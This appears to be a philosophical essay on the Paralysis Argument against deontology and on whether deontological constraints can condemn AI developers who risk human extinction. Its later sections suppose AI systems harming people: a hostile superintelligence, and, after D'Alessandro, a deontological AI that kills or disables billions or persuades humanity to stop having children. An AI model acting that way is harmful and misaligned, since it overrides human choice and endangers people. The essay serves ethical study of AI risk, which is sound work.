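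Perhaps remote deaths don't count because they result from other people's choices. If the new motorist drives carelessly, the death is his doing, not the woman's. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the case of Arms Trader, which shows that another person's choice doesn't always free us of responsibility. But the trader knows what the dictator wants the weapons for, while the woman has no reason to think her trip will produce careless drivers rather than careful ones.

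A deontologist could also appeal to the length of the causal chain. On theories like Woollard's, someone does harm only if every step between her behaviour and the harm meets certain conditions. If each of a thousand steps independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of meeting them, the chance that all of them do is about 37 per cent. In reply, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a magician who invites you on stage to press a button on a sealed box. All anyone knows about the machine inside is that it has millions of parts and that when it stops, the person in the middle of the front row will be dead. If you press the button, you kill her, however little you know about what happens inside.

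They don't say exactly where the probability calculation goes wrong. Mystery Box does show that a causal chain can be long and obscure without excusing the person who starts it. But someone who presses the button knows that a person who would otherwise go home after the show will die. The woman knows nothing like this about her trip, so the case doesn't rule out that she is excused because she couldn't predict any connection between the trip and more deaths.

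A more technical objection is that her trip can't harm most of the people it affects. On one common account, an act harms people only if they would have been better off without it. People who exist only because of the trip wouldn't have been better off without it, since they wouldn't have existed. Philosophers call this the Non-Identity Problem. If the trip eventually changes who everybody is, then on this account it can't harm anyone in the distant future.

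MacAskill and Mogensen point out that many deontologists reject this account of harm. They also note that the victims needn't owe their existence to the trip. If a motorist who exists because of the trip runs over a pedestrian who would have existed anyway, the pedestrian would have been better off without it. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by the trip also owes their existence to it. That is a guess, but even one century allows time for many deaths. The objection may still limit how much harm counts, and if it does, a great foreseeable good, such as a vaccine that saves millions of people, might outweigh the remote harms.

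### Sitting still

If the woman stays at home, she also changes the future, because other motorists reach the junction a little earlier and some of them conceive children who wouldn't otherwise have existed. It is unclear why those children's accidents should count as harms she merely allows.

In Jonathan Bennett's case Earthquake, a tremor throws you on top of another person, who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay where you are, you kill her rather than merely allow her to die. Bennett's theory was roughly that you make something happen if only a few of the ways you could have moved would have led to it. Only complete stillness leads to one exact future, so on this theory the woman on the sofa would be making that future happen. She would then do harm whether she drove or not, and the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing would give her no reason to stay at home.

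MacAskill and Mogensen reply that she could bring about a whole history without bringing about each event in it. Suppose that three people die if she sits still. If she moves in any way, only two of them die, and each of the three dies in two thirds of those cases. Most of the ways she could have moved would have led to each death, so on Bennett's theory she merely allows each one, even though only stillness leads to all three. They admit that this is hard to grasp. The example also seems not to fit the distant future, because if identities are as fragile as their argument requires, very few of the ways the woman might move today would lead to the existence of any particular person in 2500.

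Their other reply is more convincing. In a case called Explosion, Henry is lying in a sealed room. If he doesn't move, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off a bomb that will kill Bill. Henry daydreams, stays still, and the bomb kills Bill. Bennett's theory implies that Henry made this happen, but most of us would say that he let Bill die. In Warren Quinn's version, Henry is also holding a net that will catch five falling people as long as he keeps still. Surely he may keep still to save the five. Since we normally may not kill one person to save five, his stillness must be morally closer to allowing a death than to causing one.

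"The Paralysis Argument" expresses some doubt that its argument requires stillness, because it can't explain what makes Earthquake different from Explosion. It suggests that the argument would otherwise probably require something nearly as bad, such as giving in to every impulse and never making a plan. Unruh grants for the sake of argument that sitting still merely allows harm. Unruh thinks that denying this wouldn't give deontologists the result they want, because someone who can't avoid doing harm should presumably do as little of it as possible, which would require devoting herself to the distant future.

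### A life in the service of posterity

MacAskill and Mogensen think devotion to the distant future is also the best way for deontologists to avoid paralysis. In the argument, an act's foreseeable benefits are small and its unforeseeable effects are vast. The argument doesn't apply in the same way to an act meant to improve the whole long-run future, such as work to prevent an engineered pandemic that could end humanity. On Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future people, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves a hundred million lives in expectation. A benefit that large might outweigh even the remote harms.

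This permits only work with that purpose. The trip for milk is still wrong unless it somehow helps, perhaps by feeding someone who works on pandemics. As "The Paralysis Argument" puts it, "To escape paralysis, your every motion must be at the service of posterity." Deontologists would then have to drop their common complaint that consequentialism demands too much of people. "The Paralysis Argument" accepts this because it gives that complaint little weight and considers consequentialism's lack of constraints a more serious objection.

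This way out is doubtful even for someone willing to live like that. Anything that helps humanity survive also makes it more likely that people will create suffering on an enormous scale. Suppose humanity's survival would bring a 90 per cent chance of a very good future and a 10 per cent chance of an equally bad one. If causing harm counts ten times as much as giving a benefit, helping humanity survive has a value of 0.9 − 10 × 0.1, which is −0.1. The asymmetry that forbids the trip for milk could therefore forbid the work on pandemics too.

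This way out also requires judging whether one's work makes the next million years better, so it doesn't help someone who turned to constraints because she thought nobody could make such judgments.

### The butterfly and the surgeon

Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, had already used chaos theory to reach a similar result. A butterfly that flaps its wings in Brazil can set off a tornado in Texas, so even a hermit who leaves his bed only to tend his garden will almost certainly cause some deaths over his lifetime, though he will probably prevent about as many. But if it is wrong to kill one person to save five, it must also be wrong to kill N people to save N others and oneself, and staying alive has this result. The hermit also can't argue that constraints don't apply to small risks, because he is almost certain to cause some deaths. Under these constraints, he seems to be required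 to waste away or kill himself. Nye finds this absurd and concludes that there are no such constraints.

MacAskill and Mogensen consider chaos theory a distraction, partly because chaotic systems can be less sensitive to small disturbances than simpler ones. Their argument can rest on the fact that ordinary acts change the timing of conceptions. They are less sure than Nye about what deontologists should give up, since they allow deontologists to keep constraints and accept the demanding life instead.

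A deontologist might escape both versions by limiting constraints to intended harm. The philosopher David O'Brien suggested this in a reading group, according to the blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021). The idea comes from the Doctrine of Double Effect, on which harm we intend, as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than harm we merely foresee. The woman knows that her trip will probably lead to deaths, but she doesn't want them and they don't help her get milk. Harms she merely foresees would still count against the trip, but no more than equal benefits would count for it, and the remote harms and benefits are about equal.

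However, a constraint against only intended harms doesn't explain Rescue. Foot's driver doesn't intend the walker's death, since he would be glad if she could jump aside, so the constraint would let him run her over to reach the five. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* suggests that most deontologists will probably want a stronger constraint.

In Nye's more elaborate counterexample, a surgeon can save five patients either by taking one healthy person's organs or by fetching a drug, which requires driving over four people trapped in the road. She would intend the harm to the organ donor but not to the four. If only intended harm falls under a constraint, she should kill the four. It is hard to believe that she should kill three more people just to avoid a bad intention. On a strict reading of "intend", she wouldn't even intend the donor's death, since her plan would work equally well if he somehow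 survived without his organs.

Similar cases count against limiting constraints to nearby or identifiable victims. In one, a dictator will shoot five innocent people unless you either shoot one innocent person or press a button that sends robots to kill four people, chosen from a database of everyone in the world. You don't know who the four will be, but Nye thinks that is a ridiculous reason to prefer the robots. The blog post suggests that our intuitions about constraints may depend mostly on how vivid the harm is, so that we object strongly to killing someone in front of us and hardly at all to killing strangers in 2300. If constraints had no other basis, we would have poor reason to believe in them.

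But in each of these cases, the worse option kills three more people than the other, whereas the trip for milk doesn't increase the expected number of deaths. Nye shows that distance, anonymity and the lack of a bad intention don't excuse someone who makes people more likely to die. That doesn't settle whether a constraint applies when an act makes nobody more likely to die, which seems to be true of the woman's trip.

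### What about having children?

Having children tests how strong the harm-benefit asymmetry can be. A couple who have a baby cause all the suffering and pleasure in the child's life, and whatever the child and all her descendants do to other people. They can predict little of this. If the asymmetry is strong enough to forbid the trip for milk, it should forbid having children too. But most deontologists who have thought about the question believe that having children is usually permissible, and they are willing to defend unpopular views when their principles require it, as many do about eating meat. So the asymmetry probably isn't strong enough to make the Paralysis Argument work.

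On this view, the good our acts lead to may be large enough to make up for the harm, even if harm counts for more. Many lives are long and mostly free of pain, and people may judge better than philosophers whether their own lives are worth the suffering in them.

But the Paralysis Argument needs only a weak asymmetry between causing harm and allowing it. If doing good counts no more than allowing it, the remote benefits add as much to the case for staying at home as to the case for driving, so they don't affect the choice, but the remote harms do. Suppose that causing a death is 1 per cent worse than allowing one, and that a thousand people will die in remote accidents whether the woman drives or not. Driving is then worse by the equivalent of ten deaths, however many people it also saves, and the benefit of getting milk is too small to outweigh that.

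The comparison with parenthood may still show that the argument contains a mistake. But MacAskill and Mogensen could answer that a ban on having children is another absurd result of the usual constraints. Philosophers who approve of parenthood have mostly been thinking about the child, not about road accidents centuries later, so their approval isn't much evidence about remote harms.

### Harm without added risk

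Suppose you cut in front of a car without knowing that the driver is on his way to rob a bank. You delay him by three minutes, and the robbery goes a little differently. In one sense you caused that robbery, because without the delay a different one would have taken place. But nobody would say that you harmed the bank's customers.

This suggests that "cause" has two meanings. In the first sense, an act causes an event if the event wouldn't have happened in exactly that way without the act. Almost everything anyone did a few centuries ago is a cause of today's weather in this sense. In the second sense, an act causes an event by making events of that kind more likely. When scientists blame floods on carbon emissions, they mean that the emissions made such floods more likely. If doing harm requires causing it in the second sense, the woman who buys milk does no remote harm, because her trip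 makes early deaths no more likely than staying at home would.

This can't be right as a general account of doing harm. Suppose one assassin pushes aside another who is a better shot and fires first, which lowers the victim's chance of dying from 90 to 70 per cent. If the bullet hits her, he has killed her, although he made her death less likely. The reverse is also possible, since a lucky game of Russian roulette raises someone's risk without harming her.

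Unruh keeps the more natural description, on which the woman may well do harm, but argues that the woman has much less reason than usual to avoid it. Suppose Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, from which it will probably fall. That is clearly wrong. Now suppose a rock is already there and Ann replaces it with an identical one, which is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment and onto a different car. If the new rock kills a driver, Ann has done harm, but she has not put any driver in more danger.

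The trip for milk is like replacing the rock. Perhaps a man called Dave will die young in 200 years if the woman drives, while a man called Eugen will die young if she stays at home. Beforehand, she has no reason to think that her trip raises the risk for either of them, or for anyone else. Driving may cause Dave to exist, but for all she knows, staying at home would be just as likely to do so. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), the version Unruh published as an article, concludes that when an act doesn't increase anyone's risk beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. On this view, the woman has no special reason to stay at home.

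A case about vaccines makes this more plausible. An officer running a mass vaccination knows that some vials in her storeroom will give people the disease. A second storeroom has vials with the same problem, and using them would save her some paperwork. If she switches, different people will almost certainly fall ill. Switching still seems permissible, since nobody's chance of getting a bad vial has changed. Unruh adds that those who fall ill may be entitled to compensation, but this doesn't show that the officer should have acted differently. The woman can't compensate victims she will never know about, though Unruh thinks that our effects on later generations should encourage us to leave them a safer world. This duty is limited and doesn't take over our lives.

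The theory also addresses Ambulance, where a policy seems wrong even though it improves everyone's prospects. Unruh applies the constraint to each kind of harm separately. If a company sells a product that causes one cancer and prevents another, keeping the total risk the same doesn't justify the sale, because the product still makes customers more likely to get the first cancer. Likewise, the ambulance makes people more likely to be run over and killed, even though it makes them less likely to die of other injuries.

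This is the most promising reply to the Paralysis Argument, but it gives people only a weak reason not to do a harm that someone else is about to do anyway. If a rival is certain to sell the same weapons, the arms trader doesn't raise the civilians' risk by selling them, so her reason to refuse should be weak. Unruh responds that in real life we can never be sure that a victim would have died anyway, so shooting the victim removes whatever chance they had of escaping. That explains some of our reluctance, but probably not all of it, since the trader's sale would still seem wrong if the chance of escape were one in a billion.

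Dividing harms into kinds also causes a problem, as a puzzle by the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk illustrates. A train is about to kill two people on a track, and you could stop it by pushing a third person off a footbridge into its path. Deontologists say you mustn't. Now suppose the three people are inside closed suitcases and you don't know who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge improves each person's chance of survival from one in three to two in three. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, doubts that deontologists have a plausible reply.

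All three people face the same kind of death under the train, and pushing the suitcase makes it less likely for each of them. So the constraint as Unruh states it seems to allow the push, although it would forbid the same push if the suitcases were open. Unruh could forbid both pushes by treating death from a push as a separate kind of harm. But if we divide harms by cause, the woman's trip raises everyone's risk of one kind, death caused by her trip, and paralysis returns. The theory needs a way of dividing harms that forbids the push but still permits the trip.

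It also depends on the woman having no more reason to expect her trip to harm any particular person than to help them. That seems right for a trip to the supermarket, a case of what Greaves calls simple cluelessness. It is less clear for a large donation of bednets, Greaves's example of complex cluelessness. A donor who can't weigh the arguments about its remote effects can't say whether her gift raises people's risk or leaves it unchanged.

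## Whether the case against AI risk survives the replies to the Paralysis Argument

A deontologist who wants to stop AI companies needs a reply to the Paralysis Argument that permits a woman to drive to the supermarket for milk, even though some people will die centuries from now because she went. The reply must also leave the constraint on imposing risk strong enough to forbid a company from risking everyone's lives. Most of the replies permit the drive, but some do so by weakening the constraint so much that they permit the company to go ahead too.

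| Reply | May the woman fetch her milk? | Is the gamble still wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints cover only intended harm | Yes | Only if the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit |
| Harm through other agents' choices doesn't count | Mostly | Not if a user misuses the AI, and perhaps not if the AI itself chooses to kill |
| An act harms only people whom it leaves worse off | Only as regards the very distant future | Yes, unless a rival would have killed them anyway |
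| An act is permissible if it worsens nobody's prospects | Yes | Yes, if anyone would do better by waiting |
| The constraint covers only acts that raise someone's risk | Yes | Yes, if the company raises the risk |
| We may act only in the service of posterity | Only if the milk helps posterity | That depends on a long-run forecast |

### Developers who intend no deaths

AI companies don't want anyone to die, and deaths wouldn't help them sell software or cure cancer. If constraints cover only intended harm, they don't apply to gambling on AI any more than to a trip to buy milk. Foreseen harm would still count against the company, as *The Paralysis of Deontology?* points out, but only when total harms are weighed against total benefits. A machine with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass that test if its discoveries would save 100 million lives, and the test gives no reason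 to exclude people living in 2300.

Nye considers a looser idea of intention, on which an agent intends harm if she aims at some effect on a person that ends up harming him, even if she doesn't want the harm. This would cover a company that releases a model partly to find out how it behaves among the public, because the company aims to expose people to it. But the company could avoid this constraint by testing its models in private, even though a machine that escaped from the laboratory would kill just as many people.

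### Machines that choose for themselves

The remote deaths that follow from the trip for milk mostly happen through other people's choices, such as a motorist's decision to look at his phone. If such deaths don't count against the woman, she may make the trip. But then a company could deny responsibility for anything a terrorist did with its model. It might also deny responsibility for what the model did by itself, arguing that a machine that can form plans and act on them is also an agent. Making a machine more independent would then reduce its maker's responsibility, and surely it shouldn't.

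An example from MacAskill and Mogensen helps here, although they use it for another purpose. In their version of Ambulance, an onboard computer prevents the vehicle from stopping for a pedestrian when stopping would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Nobody decides at that moment to run her over, but they still think it would be wrong for the town to use the vehicle. They reject the explanation that the computer stands in for a human driver and so has to obey the same rules, because they think the purchase would be just as wrong in a world where the law required every vehicle to drive itself and nobody thought of the computer as a substitute for anyone.

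Letting a machine decide therefore doesn't remove the responsibility of the people who put it on the road. But the ambulance does what its buyers expect, while a hostile superintelligence would do what its makers hoped it wouldn't. Its makers are more like the parents of a murderer, whom we don't blame for the murder just because they had him. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, suggests that an AI could be responsible for what later copies of it do if it played a decisive and voluntary part in creating them and foresaw that people would use them to commit serious wrongs. Most parents foresee nothing of the kind, but a company whose own staff put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent does foresee something like it, although as a risk and not as a certainty.

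A reader of the blog post proposed a compromise in which responsibility shrinks with the number of decisions between an act and the harm, but never disappears for someone who set up the situation. This would excuse the woman, since thousands of decisions separate her from a crash in 2300, and leave the company responsible for most of what its machine does. But the compromise has trouble with the magician's box with millions of parts, because adding steps inside the box would reduce the responsibility of the person who presses the button, even though someone in the front row still dies.

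### Victims who are already alive

Some replies work better for the case against AI risk because the people whom AI endangers already exist. If an act harms only those who would have been better off without it, the woman doesn't harm anyone who owes his existence to her trip. A company that kills a forty-year-old can't use this defence, because its act didn't bring him into existence. But MacAskill and Mogensen note that this account of harm has trouble with cases where something else would have caused the same harm anyway. Suppose a company in a race builds a machine that kills everyone, and a rival's machine would have done so in the same week. Nobody would have been better off without the company's machine, so on this account the company has harmed no one.

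According to another reply, an act is permissible if it leaves everyone's prospects at least as good as any alternative would, and improves somebody's. The trip for milk seems to meet this condition. The woman benefits by getting her milk, and for any given person in 2300, it is as easy to imagine a chain of events in which the trip saves them as one in which it kills them. Launching superintelligence now doesn't meet the condition if even one child would have better prospects after a ten-year wait.

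A ten-year pause also fails this test, since a dying man would have better prospects if the launch came sooner. But failing the test only means that the agent can't use this defence. The usual constraints still apply, and the act may still be permissible under them. A company that launches now has to justify the risk of killing the child, whereas one that waits only fails to save the man.

Unruh's reply seems to be the best one for the deontologist. As far as anyone can tell, the woman raises nobody's risk of dying young, whereas a company building superintelligence raises everyone's if people like Häggström are right. We can also describe how the company's machine might kill people, but we can't do the same for a carton of milk. The company can't defend itself by saying that its machine will cure more people of cancer than it is likely to kill, because the constraint applies to each kind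 of harm separately.

One of Unruh's examples makes it easier to accept that remote deaths should count for so little. A demon forces you either to drive to the supermarket or to fire a gun at a sleeping stranger's hand. Only one of the gun's great many chambers is loaded, so the shot will probably hurt nobody, while the drive will almost certainly lead to someone's early death in the distant future. Almost anyone would drive, even though a duty to avoid every act that you know will lead to someone's death would require you to shoot.

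Raising a risk can't be enough to make an act wrong, because the woman raises the risk of running over a pedestrian on the way. Unruh has a separate defence for this, based on Fiona Woollard's idea that our bodies and belongings are not really ours if we may hardly use them. We may impose a risk if it is small enough and if banning acts of that type would take away too much of our control over our own lives. This allows driving and cooking on a gas stove, but not dropping stones from a balcony for fun. Unruh admits that this defence can't answer the Paralysis Argument, in which the harm is nearly certain. But it does distinguish driving from building superintelligence, because the risk of extinction isn't small and an engineer forbidden to build such a machine can still run the rest of her life as she likes.

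A company that does safety research could still try to use the theory in its favour. In another of Unruh's cases, a town with bad drivers buys an extra ambulance, which will cause some accidents, and also pays for driver training, which will prevent some. If the two measures together make nobody more likely to be in an accident with an ambulance, the constraint gives the town no reason not to buy the ambulance. The company whose models add six points to the chance of extinction, but whose research takes eight points off the danger from its rivals, might say that it is like the town.

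Whether the company's case is like the town's depends on what counts as one kind of harm. If the kind is "death caused by AI", the company lowers everyone's risk. If it is "death caused by this company's models", the company raises the risk from zero to 6 per cent. The narrower description fits the example better, because the town's training prevents accidents involving its own ambulances, but that is a weak argument for it. The theory doesn't settle which description to use, and the puzzle about the suitcases exposed the same gap. Even on the wider description, the company has to actually make people safer, just as the town would have no excuse if it bought the ambulance and only hoped to arrange the training.

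MacAskill and Mogensen propose to avoid paralysis by devoting one's life to posterity, but this doesn't settle what to do about AI. An engineer who lives for posterity may stop building superintelligence because it could cause human extinction, or she may build it faster because it could protect humanity from engineered plagues for a million years. She needs a long-run forecast to choose between the two. MacAskill and Mogensen see a "striking convergence" here between consequentialists and their opponents.

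### The campaigner who succeeds

Someone who accepts the Paralysis Argument can refuse to build superintelligence without difficulty, since the argument implies that she should do as little as possible. Campaigning for a pause does raise a difficulty, because a successful campaigner helps to bring about everything that happens afterwards.

Suppose that humanity would have died out in 2040 and that a pause on AI prevents this. The pause saves eight billion people and allows future generations to exist, which by Bostrom's estimate could add 10^16 people on Earth. If one in a thousand of those future people dies early because of someone else's actions, that is 10^13 early deaths, or more than a thousand for every life the pause saved. By the reasoning of the Paralysis Argument, someone who campaigned for the pause causes these deaths, which would not have happened if she had stayed at home,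 because the people who die would never have existed.

She will want to add that most of those 10^16 people will be glad to be alive. But this good counts for less under the harm-benefit asymmetry, and it may not count at all. D'Alessandro notes that deontologists often accept a similar asymmetry about having children. On this view, we have strong reasons not to create people with bad lives but only weak reasons, or none, to create people with good ones. If we have no reason to create people with good lives, those lives can't make up for the early deaths.

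The result for the developer is even worse. A machine that killed everyone in 2040 would prevent the 10^13 later deaths. If killing a person counts ten times as much as allowing a death, the eight billion killings weigh as much as 8 × 10^10 deaths allowed, which is less than a hundredth of the 10^13 prevented. The theory seemed to forbid risking everyone's death, but now it seems to recommend killing everyone. No reasonable deontologist would accept this, so the reasoning must contain a mistake.

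Unruh's reply doesn't obviously solve this problem. The trip for milk swaps one set of victims for another and makes nobody more likely to be harmed, but a pause that prevents extinction adds victims where there would have been none. Unruh can't answer that these people have no complaint because they wouldn't otherwise have existed. On the account of harm in the same thesis, people who suffer badly are in a harmed condition even if they owe their existence to the act that led to it. It also doesn't help much that any particular person who might be born in 2300 almost certainly won't be. A couple who knew that any child of theirs would live in agony couldn't excuse having one by saying that each possible child was very unlikely to be born.

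Perhaps the campaigner could settle for a weaker asymmetry. D'Alessandro considers giving a harm only twice the weight of an equal benefit, so that having children is permissible if the expected good is at least double the expected harm. He worries that the closer this weight gets to one, the more the theory looks like consequentialism. With a weight of two, Foot's driver may run over the walker to save five people, and forbidding that would take a weight of more than five.

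Let b be the chance that humanity's survival leads to a very bad future, and suppose that it otherwise leads to an equally good one. If harm counts k times as much as benefit, helping humanity survive is worth (1 − b) − k × b, which is positive only if k is less than (1 − b)/b. With a 10 per cent chance of a bad future, k must be below nine, so a deontologist who sets k at, say, seven can protect the walker and still campaign for survival. With a 20 per cent chance, k must be below four, and she can't do both. She can do both only if b is less than one in six. She therefore has to estimate whether the chance of a bad future is nearer to 10 per cent or 20, even though she adopted constraints to avoid having to guess how the far future will go.

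I think most people would say the better reply is to point out how many other acts the argument condemns. A surgeon who saves a young woman's life makes it more likely that her descendants will exist, and some of them will hurt people. Nobody thinks the surgeon should have let her die. Unruh's list of people who contribute to a road accident without having "done" it includes the doctor who once cured the driver. Whatever principle clears the doctor probably clears the campaigner too, since both protect people from a threat and leave them to live their own lives.

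It is hard to say what that principle is. It can't be that the later harm depends on other people's choices, because the harm from the arms trader's sale does too. One difference is that the trader knows what a particular customer plans to do, while the doctor knows of no such plan. Unruh thinks this sort of restriction doesn't answer the Paralysis Argument, because the doctor can foresee that some harm will follow, even if she can't foresee which. Deontologists therefore still need to explain why the doctor's case is different, but they need that explanation to justify ordinary medical treatment too, so the campaigner is in no worse a position than the surgeon.

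A government that orders a pause might avoid the problem. Unruh mentions that some philosophers doubt whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to states. If it doesn't, the government needn't worry about having caused crimes in 2300. But it also can't defend a ban on AI research by saying that it would merely be allowing patients to die. It would have to compare the outcomes of a pause with the outcomes of going ahead.

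### Deontologists who favour extinction

D'Alessandro is mainly concerned with what would happen if engineers taught a powerful machine to follow deontological rules. He argues that several standard versions of deontology could lead the machine to favor human extinction, even though deontology might look like the safest morality to give it because so many of its rules forbid harm.

The best-known argument that having children is wrong comes from the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that most human lives are very bad. D'Alessandro shows that someone who accepts the harm-benefit asymmetry can reach the same conclusion without that premise. Having a child causes all the pains of the child's life as well as all the pleasures. If an act that causes harm is permissible only when its benefits are dramatically greater than the harm, and the good in an ordinary life isn't dramatically greater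 than the bad, then having children is wrong even if most people are fairly happy.

If constraints are agent-relative, a machine that believed this must not create people itself, but it needn't stop parents from doing so. D'Alessandro sees two ways it could still become dangerous. First, people might want to use it to settle other planets or mass-produce digital minds. Some philosophers hold that we should violate a few rights now if this is the only way to keep ourselves from violating many more later. A machine that agreed might kill or disable ten billion people to avoid helping to create 10^23. Second, the machine could prefer a world in which everybody obeys the rule against having children, and it might be able to persuade us to obey it too.

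This adds to the case against developers. Häggström fears a machine whose makers fail to give it human values, whereas D'Alessandro describes makers who give it values that respectable philosophers defend and still put everyone in danger. Most people who found that their favourite theory recommended extinction would take this as strong evidence against the theory, but he worries that we can't rely on a machine to do the same. A machine that weighed many moral ideas against one another might do so, so the argument is better grounds for caution about strict theories than for expecting disaster from every attempt to make AI moral.

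If the objection to AI companies were simply that they endanger people who haven't agreed to it, it would condemn every parent as well. Philosophers have argued against having children on the principle that nobody may seriously harm another person without consent, because a child can't consent beforehand to the pains of life. Having a child also makes it certain that the child will die.

The second premise of the case against developers avoids this by requiring either consent or an adequate justification. A mother can usually justify herself to her daughter by pointing to the life she gave her, which the daughter will probably be glad to have. An AI company risks lives that people already have and could keep without the company. That seems a sufficient answer, but it means the campaigner can't treat lack of consent as decisive by itself.

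Some versions of deontology can't explain why extinction is so bad. Followers of John Taurek deny that the deaths of a million people are worse than the death of one, because nobody suffers a million deaths. Some of them would choose between two groups by tossing a coin weighted by the number of people in each. D'Alessandro calculates that using this method to choose between losing half of humanity and losing all of it would lead to extinction one time in three. A follower of Taurek can still object to an AI company on behalf of each person it endangers, but can offer little guidance to a government that must choose between a small disaster and a total one.

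### Stakes large enough to override a constraint

Many of us agree with threshold deontologists that enough good can override a constraint. Nye suggests that we may painlessly kill one person to save the other billions from the most agonising deaths imaginable, and only a very firm absolutist would disagree. But superintelligence may be the one project whose makers can plausibly claim that it would do enough good to reach the threshold.

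Suppose killing is permissible when it saves at least a million lives for every person killed. A machine with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone will kill 800 million people in expectation, so building it would have to save 8 × 10^14 lives. Even saving every living person from an early death would fall short of this by a factor of 100,000. But if building the machine raised the chance that Bostrom's 10^16 future people get to live by eight percentage points overall, it would meet the threshold exactly.

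So a developer who wants to override the constraint has to appeal to the distant future. The campaigner could reply that only benefits to people now alive can override a constraint. But if constraints have a threshold because we shouldn't let a catastrophe happen in order to obey them, it is hard to see why a catastrophe in 2300 shouldn't count. She could instead reply that nobody knows whether building superintelligence now would raise the chance of a good long future by eight percentage points or lower it by twenty, and that a constraint stays in force until somebody shows that enough is at stake.

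Threshold deontologists need something like that second reply even for ordinary killings, so it isn't just a convenient way to win this argument. If the mere possibility of enormous remote benefits could override a constraint, no constraint would ever bind anyone. The bandit Richard could have said that killing Angie might, for all he knew, save millions of people two thousand years later, and in the story it would have.

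But Richard had no more reason to expect a monster among Angie's descendants than a saint. An AI developer, by contrast, can offer specific arguments that superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers for a very long time, and critics can offer specific arguments for the opposite. This is a case of complex cluelessness, so some reasonable probability assignments will put the benefits above the threshold and some below. We could say that the constraint gives way only if all of them put the benefits above the threshold, or that it gives way if any of them does. The first rule fits how we treat other serious wrongs. A man who breaks into a house needs better evidence than the possibility of a fire inside. But threshold deontology is compatible with either rule.

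If a developer can't risk our lives for the sake of people in the year 3000, the campaigner can't support bombing foreign data centres for their sake either.

An absolutist doesn't have to estimate how much good the far future holds, because no amount of it would matter. But she does have to say how large a risk must be before she forbids it, and D'Alessandro points out a further weakness in any such limit, which is that it gives no reason to prefer one forbidden act to another. If every option exceeds the limit, it gives us no reason to cause a thousand deaths rather than the extinction of humanity. Governments in an AI race could easily face such a choice, for example between a 10 per cent risk from a project they run at home and a 20 per cent risk from a joint project with a careless ally.

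D'Alessandro cites the philosopher Mitch Barrington's list of what a good theory would do instead. It would forbid acts with a high enough chance of violating a duty, whatever their benefits, but let benefits justify small enough risks. It would still require people to make any violation as mild as possible. According to D'Alessandro, no widely accepted theory does all this. The campaigner can reasonably say that the risk from building superintelligence is well above the limit any sensible version would set, as long as the chance of disaster really is near 10 per cent.

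### Setting aside what nobody can foresee

People who work on cluelessness have looked for another way to act on near-term reasons. Anthony DiGiovanni stresses that we are unaware of many of the possibilities, as well as ignorant of the probabilities. A Victorian who tried to list the long-run effects of burning coal could have given a probability to every future she thought of and still left out nuclear war and the internet. Someone who adds up the effects of a pause over the next thousand years probably leaves out most of what will matter, and she can't correct for this because she doesn't know whether the missing effects are good or bad.

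Jesse Clifton and others have explored a response called bracketing. Roughly, if we have no idea whether an act is better or worse for some people, but can tell that it is better for the rest, we set the first group aside and act for the sake of the second. A donor who can't tell how bednets will affect the population of 2300 may still give them because they protect children from malaria. Likewise, someone who can't tell whether an AI pause makes the year 3000 better or worse could support it because it protects people alive today.

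Bracketing doesn't need constraints, so even a consequentialist could find it attractive. It also avoids the objection to Lenman based on the case of Button, because it doesn't set effects aside for being improbable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people still counts if no comparable effect offsets it.

The method's verdict depends, though, on how we divide people into groups. A pause might delay a drug for some elderly patients, protect everyone else now alive, and have unknowable effects on posterity. If we set aside only posterity, the pause looks good. But if we group posterity with the people the pause protects, we can't tell whether the pause is better or worse for them as a whole. We then set that group aside, which leaves only the patients, and the pause looks bad. The obvious fix is to set aside as few people as possible, which favours the pause here. In other cases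 there may be several equally good ways to do that, and they may give different verdicts.

It can also seem callous to leave out most of the people an act will affect. The campaigner knows that a pause will make an enormous difference to future people, yet she proposes to decide as if it made none. She can answer that those people do matter, and that if she learned tomorrow that a pause would probably ruin their lives, she would count that against it. Until then, she relies on her concern for the living, because her concern for future people doesn't help her decide whether to support a pause.

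An engineer who refuses to build superintelligence because it would wrong the people it endangers doesn't need bracketing, since her reason doesn't depend on the total effects of refusing. A campaigner for a pause does need it, or something like it, because she wants to protect people and has to claim that a pause would do so. Unawareness can be a problem for her even over the next twenty years, since a pause might provoke a reaction abroad that nobody has thought of. But officials could see that reaction and change the policy, while nobody alive today will be able to correct a mistake about the year 3000.
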